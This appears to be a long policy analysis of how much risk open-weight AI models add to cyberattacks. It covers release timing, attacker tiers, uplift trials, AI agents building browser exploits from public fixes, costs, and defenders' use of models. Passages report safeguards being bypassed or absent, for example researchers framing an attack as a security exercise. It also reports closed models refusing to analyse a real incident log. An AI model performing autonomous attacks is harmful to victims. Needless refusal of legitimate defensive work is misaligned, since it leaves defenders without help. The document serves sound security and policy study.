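Suppose attackers with a certain open model do $100 million more damage each month than they would with closed models alone. Developer A releases such a model at the start of January. Developer B will release an equally capable one at the start of March, whatever A does, and developer C will follow in May. A's release gives attackers this capability two months earlier, which adds $200 million of damage. B's and C's releases add nothing, because attackers already have A's model by then.

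These separate assessments add up to $200 million in damage for the year. But if nobody released a model of this kind, attackers would do $1.2 billion less damage that year. The other $1 billion results from the practice of open release, and no single assessment includes it.

The same thing can happen as models improve. If each release is slightly better than the last, each developer can report a small increase in risk, and after two years attackers may have a model that no developer would have been willing to release in a single step. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of compounding.

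A gap of two months is realistic for 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, was better at hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after its launch on August 14, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed, attackers might have had to wait about six weeks for a model as good.

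The most uncertain number in the example is the $100 million a month. If attackers can easily get round the safeguards on closed models, they would lose little without open ones, and the true figure would be much lower. It would also fall over time as defenders fixed the flaws that the model can find. But if the safeguards work, open releases limit how long they are useful, because an attacker whom a closed model refuses can get similar help from an open one after the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured.

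### What one developer can control

Developer A can reply that it can't stop B from publishing in March. If A held back, it would lose users, deprive researchers of the weights, and delay attackers by only two months. On this view, A should weigh the benefits of its release against $200 million of damage rather than $1.2 billion.

This is a good reply if B's plans don't depend on A's. But developers compete for users, learn from one another's published models, and can point to each other's releases to justify their own. If A's release leads B to publish sooner, or to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed, A has added more than two months of exposure. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly one company's release affects another's.

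The results of Project Glasswing's head start suggest that a two-month delay can be useful. A delay helps much less if defenders don't have access to a comparable model during that time, or if the people who run the affected software don't install the fixes.

The reply also doesn't work for someone who can make rules for several developers at once. A government with authority over A, B and C should consider the full $1.2 billion, along with everything that people would lose without open models. If C is in another country and the government has authority only over A and B, a ban would delay the model until C's release in May, preventing $400 million of damage. American regulators are in roughly this position, because the open models that are strongest at hacking come from China. An agreement between the two governments could cover most of the leading developers, though it would be much harder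 to reach. So the right estimate of what an open release adds differs for a company, a government and a group of governments, even if they agree on all the facts.

### How developers use these comparisons

Some developers have written comparisons of this kind into their safety policies. In February 2025, Meta reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. A model that only helped people do what they could already do would not be in this category, although Meta said it would not release one that gave them significant help. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

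OpenAI's rule makes sense for a single company, since strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can go elsewhere. But if every company had a rule like it, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. SecureWorld similarly argues that the release of GLM-5.2 changes the case for restricting Mythos. That may be right for finding bugs, where its article says the two models were level, but it is less convincing for building exploits, where GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview.

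Z.ai dealt with the risk mainly by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks. It also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reports, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Casper and colleagues recommend studying staged releases like this because they let a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it gives up control of the model.

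However, a two-week delay leaves little time to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. It might still be worthwhile, since in the invented example it would reduce the damage that A's release adds from $200 million to $150 million. The checks also didn't produce strong safeguards, judging by how often Anthropic later got past them. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Its restrictions on access were therefore temporary, while the registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic last as long as the companies keep them.

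Z.ai's published scores compare GLM-5.3 with closed models, including Mythos 5. In one timed test, according to Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed models, but few attackers could use Mythos 5. Kimi K3 is a more informative baseline because anyone could already download it when GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai's reported ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was 22 points higher than CAISI's score for Kimi K3. Different testers ran the benchmark, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is much larger than the slight improvement that the relative argument depends on. GLM-5.3 appears to have been much better at building exploits than the models attackers could already download.

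Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights. In principle, this is better than delaying the release, because the reduction stays in every downloaded copy unless someone trains the ability back in. But the model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges.

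## What weak attackers lack and what a model supplies

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what that attacker lacks. An attack takes skill and time, but also money, computing power, infrastructure (such as servers that don't lead back to the attacker), access to victims, a way to turn the results into cash, and a willingness to risk arrest.

### Attackers by tier

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted attackers into three tiers by intent, skill and resources. The bottom tier consists of novices with few resources: opportunistic criminals, less-skilled hackers for hire, and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. The middle tier contains organised crime groups, capable states and companies that sell hacking tools to states, all of which are skilled but have limited budgets. The top tier contains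 the most capable states, which have plenty of money and expertise in both hacking and AI.

Most other resources follow roughly the same order. A lone novice may have spare time but has little money, few servers and no trusted way to launder a ransom. An established crime group has staff, regular suppliers of stolen passwords and people who move its money, though the police can disrupt any of these. A state agency can spend months on one target, and its staff rarely face arrest at home. If it wants secrets or disruption, it doesn't need to make money from the attack.

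Attackers' willingness to take risks doesn't follow this order. A profitable gang has a business to lose and may avoid targets that would bring in the police, while a teenager who doesn't expect to get caught may attack anything.

### Which resources a model can replace

A model replaces skill most directly. It also saves time, because an agent can work while its owner sleeps and several copies can work at once. A group that uses agents can save money by hiring fewer programmers, but it has to pay for computing power, which older hacking tools hardly needed.

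Models help less with infrastructure. An agent can configure a server, but somebody has to rent or hijack the machine first and find another when the hosting company shuts it down. Beginners can already buy some of this from other criminals. *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank (Hamin and Scott, 2024), points out that ransomware services sometimes supply the infrastructure along with the program. So writing ransomware was not much of an obstacle for many criminals even before models could help with it.

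Models can partly supply access to victims, by gathering names from public sources and writing persuasive messages. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which reports Meta's security tests of its open-weight Llama 3 models, had several models try to talk a simulated victim into a security mistake. On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, human graders gave the largest Llama 3 model 2.62, the closed GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 and the open Mixtral 8x22b 1.53. The test used only four graders and ten conversations per model, and another model played the victim, so the scores are weak evidence of how often real people would be fooled. Hamin and Scott cite two studies in which emails by experienced humans fooled more people than emails by a model. A criminal who writes badly in the victim's language has more to gain from a model than an experienced writer does.

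Models help least with turning an attack into money. Someone with stolen passwords needs a buyer, and someone who has locked a company's files needs a way to receive and launder the ransom. A model can explain how others have done this, but it can't supply the accounts or trustworthy accomplices. Neither NCSC nor Hamin and Scott include payment among the stages of attack they rate.

A model can't remove the risk of prison either. Running one privately leaves no logs with its developer, but the attack still leaves traces on the victim's network, on rented servers and in payment records. A beginner who relies on an agent may not know what traces it has left.

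### How much AI helps at each stage

NCSC forecast how much AI would help each tier of attacker up to 2025, using four grades in ascending order: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. Hamin and Scott asked whether the models of early 2024 could make sophisticated attackers better, and whether the models could bring in more unsophisticated attackers or let those attackers do more.

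| Stage | Weak attackers, NCSC | Most capable states, NCSC | Weak attackers, Hamin and Scott | Sophisticated attackers, Hamin and Scott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Yes | Maybe |
| Phishing and other social engineering | Significant uplift, from a low base | Uplift | Yes | Yes |
| Finding flaws or building tools | Moderate uplift, from a low base | Realistic possibility of uplift | No | No, but likely to improve |
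| Spreading through the network | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Maybe, if reliable enough | No |
| Stealing data or doing damage | Uplift (theft only) | Uplift (theft only) | Maybe, if reliable enough | No |
| Avoiding detection | Not rated | Not rated | No | No, but likely to improve |

Both assessments predicted that weak attackers would gain most from help with research and deception, and less from help with the technical core of an attack. These gains start "from a low base". If one in 10,000 people falls for a beginner's emails, and a model raises that to one in 2,000, the beginner does five times better but may still do worse than an expert without a model.

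NCSC rated the uplift to weak attackers' tools as moderate, even though it expected only people who were already capable to benefit from help with exploits. Both can be true if novices gain mainly from simple malware or from tools that others have built. NCSC did expect groups in the middle tier to pass AI-enabled tools down to novices.

Hamin and Scott also drew on their own small experiment. Over a week in June 2023, four people played online games that teach hacking, using either ChatGPT or Google. Three had never written code and the fourth had three years' experience. ChatGPT was good at writing short commands, and participants found it much quicker than searching. It was less helpful with open-ended problems, and beginners had trouble noticing its mistakes. It once gave a 30-character string with 25 characters in the right place, including those at the start and end. One participant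 spent more than an hour following a wrong answer.

An agent is less likely to leave its user stuck in this way, because it can test its own code. Hamin and Scott warned that more reliable code and greater autonomy would change their ratings, and models have since improved greatly in both. Some of the 2024 judgements are now out of date. NCSC expected weak attackers to gain nothing at only one stage, spreading through a network, but by December 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro could sometimes carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, at least when nobody was defending it.

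In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. NCSC expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on existing models and sell the result as a service, which would help novices gather information and cause disruption. It also thought that capable open models probably made it easier to build specialised tools for both attack and defence. Breaking into a small, undefended test network is far from what NCSC means by an advanced attack, so the forecast may still prove right, but a beginner can harm a badly protected business without an advanced attack.

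### Faster experts and new attackers

Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 100 hours, 60 of them spent on the exploit, and a model cuts those 60 hours to one. The attack now takes 41 hours, so the attacker works about 2.4 times faster. The other 40 hours of work remain, so even a model that produced the exploit instantly would make the attacker only 2.5 times faster, a limit programmers call Amdahl's law.

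With the model's help, a novice who could never have built the exploit can carry out the attack, provided they can do everything else. If the other steps take the novice three times as long as they take the expert, the whole attack takes 121 hours. A novice who can't find a victim or collect the money still can't complete the attack, even though the model saves 60 hours of work.

The same model can therefore mostly help existing attackers or mostly add new ones, depending on how many novices can do everything besides the exploit. Suppose there are 100 skilled attackers and 1,000 novices who want to attack, each with 2,000 hours a year to spend. Without the model, the skilled attackers make 2,000 attempts a year in total and the novices make none. With it, the skilled attackers make about 4,900. If 5% of the novices can do the rest of the work, they add about 830 attempts, and most of the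 increase comes from people who were already attacking. If half of them can, they add about 8,300, which is more than the skilled attackers make.

Building an exploit is plausibly the step that stops weak attackers. In attacks on flaws that already have a public fix, it has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and money. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes without help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

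An agent that researches targets and moves through networks can also reduce the other 40 hours, which helps both groups but may also raise the share of novices who can finish. The investors Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe a campaign in which one operator directed a few hundred agents running on a cheap open-weight model. This does not show that the operator was a novice.

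### Epoch AI's experiments on Firefox and Chrome

In October 2026, Epoch AI published the most direct test of whether an open model removes the exploit barrier. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use the security fixes in Mozilla's public source code to attack Firefox during the patch gap. The setup was designed to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources.

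KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that researchers had an open model try to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor who clicked on nothing. They gave it the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the release date. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to work out which changes concerned security. After an initial instruction, it worked without help.

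GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that weren't working and combined several partial results, the kind of work Hamin and Scott's beginners had struggled with.

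All six attempts succeeded, but they weren't independent, which makes the result less conclusive. The attacks on the newest versions all relied on the same unpublished second flaw, which the model found again by itself in every attempt, according to KIberblick. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, and they have not shown that GLM-5.3 can compromise the new version.

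The $1,000 figure also excludes the cost of preparatory work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. That is at least $16,700 for each of the six versions.

A real novice could avoid some of this expense, because an attacker doesn't need to recreate offline what was public on a past date or repeat a success six times to show it is reliable. But part of the money presumably went on learning what worked, and a novice would have to pay for that too. Although the setup limited what the model knew, the researchers themselves still knew how to choose a target, build a test environment and recognise a real success.

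Setup costs fall sharply once someone shares a working setup. If a skilled criminal sold one, as the makers of exploit kits did, a buyer could start at closer to $1,000 per exploit. A high setup cost therefore protects against the first novice who tries, but may not protect against later ones.

Even $1,000 may be a lot for someone who has no way to make money from the exploit. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an exploit that takes two days to build has about five days of use before the next version arrives, although some users will update late. Keeping up with every release would cost around $52,000 a year. A criminal group with a steady supply of visitors and buyers for stolen logins could earn that back, but a lone novice with no visitors could not.

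Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues say this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be such a model. An expensive failure still matters to a novice, even if a later attempt would have worked. The researchers spent similar amounts on the two browsers, and an attacker can't be sure beforehand which target will repay the money.

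### Trials with human participants

Exploit experiments measure a model's own abilities, whereas uplift trials test whether having a model changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants a model and compare them with other people, or with the same people, working without one.

In 2024 Meta ran an early trial of this kind with the largest Llama 3 model. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems. Participants spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour with the model as well. The model produced no statistically significant improvement in how much of an attack they completed, and novices benefited only marginally.

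Every participant used the model in the second hour, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Success also varied so much from person to person that the study could have detected only a large effect. Still, the result fits Meta's other finding that Llama 3 failed at exploitation and at keeping its access when it tried to carry out the phases of a ransomware attack by itself. Joshua Saxe, who co-wrote the study, called the open-weight GLM-5.2 a security emergency two years later.

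AISI later commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a much larger trial on less-skilled attackers, which lasted from September 2025 to January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI. Participants attempted three complete attack chains, which involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The AI group used closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

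Access to AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether people finished a whole attack, and hardly anyone completed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences weren't significant either.

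A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an effect. Suppose 40 novices worked with AI and 40 without, and 50% of those with AI finished, compared with 32% of those without. The difference is 18 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +39. That result would be consistent with a useless tool or with one that more than doubled the number of successful novices.

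Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seem to have given beginners the basic skills, the motivation or both to continue. Motivation matters because many people who might have become attackers probably gave up soon after they started. A tool that gets such people past the early steps could increase the number of attackers even if it never helps with the hardest ones.

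Safeguards also slowed some participants in the trial. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who did, or about one in five AI users, needed at least three follow-up messages. An equally capable open model without refusals would have avoided these delays, so the trial may slightly understate how much such a model could have helped.

Hacking contests involve many more people but give weaker evidence, since teams choose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest with 36 challenges, run by the training company Hack The Box. Among teams that attempted a challenge, about 73% of the 120 AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the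 best AI team.

This fits the idea that AI helps weaker hackers most, but teams that could set up an agent and connect it to the contest may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with. Hack The Box calls the contest the most operationally realistic data available on the question, but realistic challenges don't correct for teams choosing whether to use an agent.

The people with the most to gain from agents may also be slow to adopt them. In another of the company's 2026 contests, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, while weaker teams mostly did not, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. But the competitors had come to test themselves, and a criminal who only wants money has less reason to do without help.

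### From chatbots to agents

The RAND trial was already becoming dated when it came out, because its participants used AI as a chatbot. They had to understand the advice, carry it out and report back on what went wrong. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models.

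The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when processes stopped responding. The researchers concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do tasks that both novices and fairly technical users could not do in 2025.

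No novices took part in this follow-up, so it measures what the agents can do, not how much they help novices. The people supervising the agents had just run a trial on the challenges, which may have made them better supervisors than beginners, even if they kept their prompts simple. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. But the gap between the two studies is too large for these points to explain. Much of what the 2025 participants lacked was the ability to act on advice, which people don't need when an agent acts for them.

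Opus 4.6 is a closed model, and Sperisen and colleagues tested no open ones. But two government institutes later found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, so a model with close to this ability could probably be downloaded by the time RAND published its results in June. GLM-5.2 did less well on long attacks, and it is unclear how it would do on RAND's challenges.

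Sperisen and colleagues also warn that these challenges may be getting too easy to measure anything useful, because the systems under attack have no active defenses. A beginner with an agent might break into such a system within an hour, but lose access to a real one after setting off an alarm and not knowing how to respond. For legal reasons, none of these trials asked participants to keep servers running, collect money or choose a victim who would pay. They therefore tested the resources that models supply best and left out those that novices may still lack.

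### What it costs to run an open model

Open models tend to be cheaper to use than closed ones of similar skill. AISI estimated from developers' advertised prices that one attempt at its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

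An attacker cares more about the cost of a success than the cost of an attempt, so a model that never succeeds is useless at any price. If a $46 attempt works one time in ten, each success costs $460 on average. If an $85 attempt works six times in ten, each success costs about $142, so the more expensive model is the better buy.

Low prices matter most for crimes that depend on trying many victims. If 1% of attempts succeed and each success earns $1,000, an attempt earns $10 on average. An attacker who pays $46 per attempt loses money, but one who pays $1.19 makes a profit. A cheap model that is barely good enough could therefore make it profitable to attack small businesses and individuals who were not worth attacking before. The difference between $46 and $85 is irrelevant to a ransomware gang seeking a million-dollar payment.

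Running a large model privately is much more expensive, because its weights have to fit in fast memory. The space they need is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so it takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or 500 at half a byte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the larger version needs eight chips and the smaller one at least four, with little memory left for the computation itself. Kimi K3 probably needs at least as much memory. A server with eight H200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which an organised group might afford but a lone novice almost certainly couldn't.

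Many more people could afford to rent the chips than to buy them. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour per chip, eight chips would cost about $1,150 for 48 hours, the limit Epoch AI set for each attempt on Firefox. It is often cheaper still to pay a company that hosts the model and charges by the token, because many users can share one server. People could also run GLM-5.3-flash at home, though it is less capable than the full model used to attack Firefox.

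A novice who pays for hosted access gives up much of the privacy that makes open weights attractive to attackers. So far, hosts seem to make little use of what they can see. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards or refusals at any company they used to run GLM-5.3, including Z.ai itself. They presented the work as a security exercise, but say that it otherwise looked just like a real attack. A host that doesn't block an attack may still keep records of it, and the police could use them months later to track down a customer who paid with a traceable card.

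## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Both a program's owner and an attacker can use a model to find flaws in the program. The marginal risk of releasing the model is therefore the extra harm that attackers do with it minus the harm that defenders prevent with it.

Suppose attacks on some piece of software cause $10 million of damage a year. A new open model doubles the damage attackers can do with each remaining flaw, while defenders use the same model to remove some of the flaws. If damage is proportional to the number of flaws, defenders have to remove half of them to keep the damage at $10 million. The damage rises to $14 million if they remove 30% and falls to $8 million if they remove 60%.

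In practice, defenders may have to remove more flaws, because an attacker often needs only one. If a program has ten usable flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each, the attacker has a 65% chance of finding at least one. Removing five of the ten only lowers that chance to 41%.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Defenders own the code, so they can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, thinks AI that finds flaws is also worth more to defenders than to attackers because once defenders fix a flaw, no attacker can use it again.

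Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of a search by both sides. A program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each searching at random, and defenders fix whatever they find. The expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is then:

*zero-days = A × (N − D) / N*

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find 10, attackers end up with about nine zero-days. They have about 25 if each side finds 50, about nine again if each finds 90, and none if both find everything. At first, extra searching mostly turns up flaws that the other side has missed, which helps attackers. That advantage shrinks as defenders miss fewer flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that better tools for finding flaws would probably help attackers first and defenders eventually, though they called the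 short-term effect ambiguous.

Whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends largely on how often the two sides find the same flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that they rarely do, so defenders' searching takes little away from attackers. Katie Moussouris's estimate, which predates the current AI models, supports this. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that she put the overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, overlaps that small mean defenders have found only a small share of the flaws, so more searching by both sides would help attackers.

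AI may be increasing the overlap between the flaws that different groups find. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within weeks of one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe had suggested that automated tools might have this effect. Their model predicts that greater overlap would favour defenders, but only because it assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it.

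### Project Glasswing

Most of the evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

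Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By May 22 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated the severity of 6,202 of them as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 91% of the flaws they checked to be real, but only 62% to be as severe as the model had rated them. One real flaw, in a cryptography library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

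Glasswing is good evidence of what a strong model can do for defenders, but it doesn't support releasing such a model openly. Mythos Preview is closed, and Glasswing's partners benefited partly because attackers didn't have it.

### Defenders using open models

Z.ai replies that small security teams and volunteer developers need these tools too, and shouldn't have to rely on a few companies for access. When it launched GLM-5.3, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", Axios reports. Besides scanning open-source projects for bugs, it promised to give their developers access to its models for defensive work.

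The main evidence for this view is the 2,436 vulnerabilities that Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding, including 1,097 of high or critical severity. But on August 18, Z.ai's public register listed only 53 as disclosed. The other 2,383 were still under embargo, meaning that their finders and the software's developers were keeping them secret. Blanco also notes that a single security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the findings, so volunteers working alone might find much less.

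Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in is a clearer case of an open model doing something that closed ones wouldn't. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring caught the intrusion, but its staff then had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The closed models they tried first rejected the log because it was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that these models included Claude Opus and Fable.

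The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. It took them hours rather than days to reconstruct the timeline and identify which login details the intruders had touched, and they did it without sending the stolen login details in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

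How much an open release benefits defenders also depends on what they could get without it. Anthropic already exempts approved security professionals from some safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. If every defender could get approval quickly, an open release would help attackers much more than defenders. Access has widened but is still limited. Project Glasswing expanded to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and in August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through a security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Open models remain useful to organisations that can't get approval, can't wait for it, or can't send their data to another company.

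### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Defenders have fixed far fewer flaws than they have found. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source projects it scans:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
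| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

The stages don't follow in strict order, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check. Some may be false alarms. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported, up from 6% in May, but the number of reports without a fix had tripled to almost 4,500.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counts even fewer fixes, 217 in total, with only 15 added since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked both counts and found that VulnCheck had used only the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The figure of 629 also includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Neither count includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells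 vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products. But Anthropic also has a product to promote, and Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic has withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

Maintainers have to read each report, reproduce the problem, and write and test a fix. False or exaggerated reports also take time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, described spending hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos. Only one proved to be a vulnerability, and it was minor. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports to curl from Anthropic's scanner, the project's maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams"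 (Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers, who also have to go through a formal disclosure process.

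Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a different result when defenders fix only some of the flaws they find. Suppose they fix 12%. If both sides find all 100 flaws in a program, attackers can still use 88 of them, compared with none in the original model. As long as defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, attackers keep gaining as both sides search more thoroughly. Mozilla and the companies patching their own code may well fix more than half, but many open-source projects appear to fix far less than that.

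A backlog of unfixed flaws does less damage if attackers ignore most of them, as they did before AI. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the important flaws in time.

### Fixes that reveal flaws

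Even a completed fix can help attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they publish their changes as they make them. Keeping source code private offers some protection, but Ament and colleagues expect that protection to weaken as models get better at turning finished programs back into readable code.

Attackers may not need the fix to write an exploit. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn smaller public clues into working exploits, which makes embargoes less effective. In the April discussion to which Lang contributed, another participant argued that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Defenders benefit in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when both sides find the same flaws, but in practice this overlap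 can hurt them. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days achieves little if an attacker can find it while the maintainer is still working on the fix.

Another weakness arises when developers fix a flaw in a program's newest code but forget to copy the fix into the versions people use. Anyone can then read about the flaw in the public code and attack the released version. Roi Nisimi, who searches for these "backport gaps", discusses them with Bressers (2026) in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. Finding them used to be very hard but is now very easy. Defenders can search for them too, and have the advantage that somebody has already written the fix.

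### Weak attackers and weak defenders

Defenders' average performance matters less when attackers can choose the weakest targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that lag in their defences, which it calls trailing-edge organisations. It warns that AI could lead to far more attacks by replacing scarce skilled people. A weak attacker with a model could target a local clinic that hasn't installed last year's updates instead of trying to beat Google's security team.

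Many such organisations are slow for practical reasons. A hospital can't easily restart a scanner that patients need, and may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update. A small firm may have nobody whose job is to install updates. Home routers and cameras often stay in use for years after their makers stop supporting them. In July 2026 the US government added a 2021 flaw in DD-WRT, a replacement operating system for routers, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, according to a bulletin from the training company SANS.

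Suppose a model cuts the time attackers need to turn a public fix into an exploit from 30 days to two.

| Time taken to install the fix | Days exposed before | Days exposed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 0 | 5 |
| 30 days | 0 | 28 |
| 90 days | 60 | 88 |
| Never | All days after day 30 | All days after day 2 |

An organisation that takes a month to install updates used to be safe and is now exposed for four weeks. One that never updates was already exposed almost all the time, so the extra 28 days hardly matter. But few vulnerabilities ever got public exploit code, so the work of writing an exploit partly protected organisations that never patched. A capable open model could remove some of that protection by producing exploits that nobody would otherwise have written.

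Defenders in this position gain little from a model that finds flaws, because they can't rewrite the software they buy and their main problem is installing fixes that already exist. Models could help them in other ways, such as spotting suspicious activity or planning updates. One Glasswing partner, a bank, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But that bank had early access to one of the best models, and a small clinic might not have anyone to read the alerts.

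Research by Aspen Digital, which looks for reductions in threats, vulnerabilities and damage across cyberspace, suggests that defenders as a whole may be improving, especially in software security. New software could keep getting safer while old systems become easier to attack.

### How long a head start is worth

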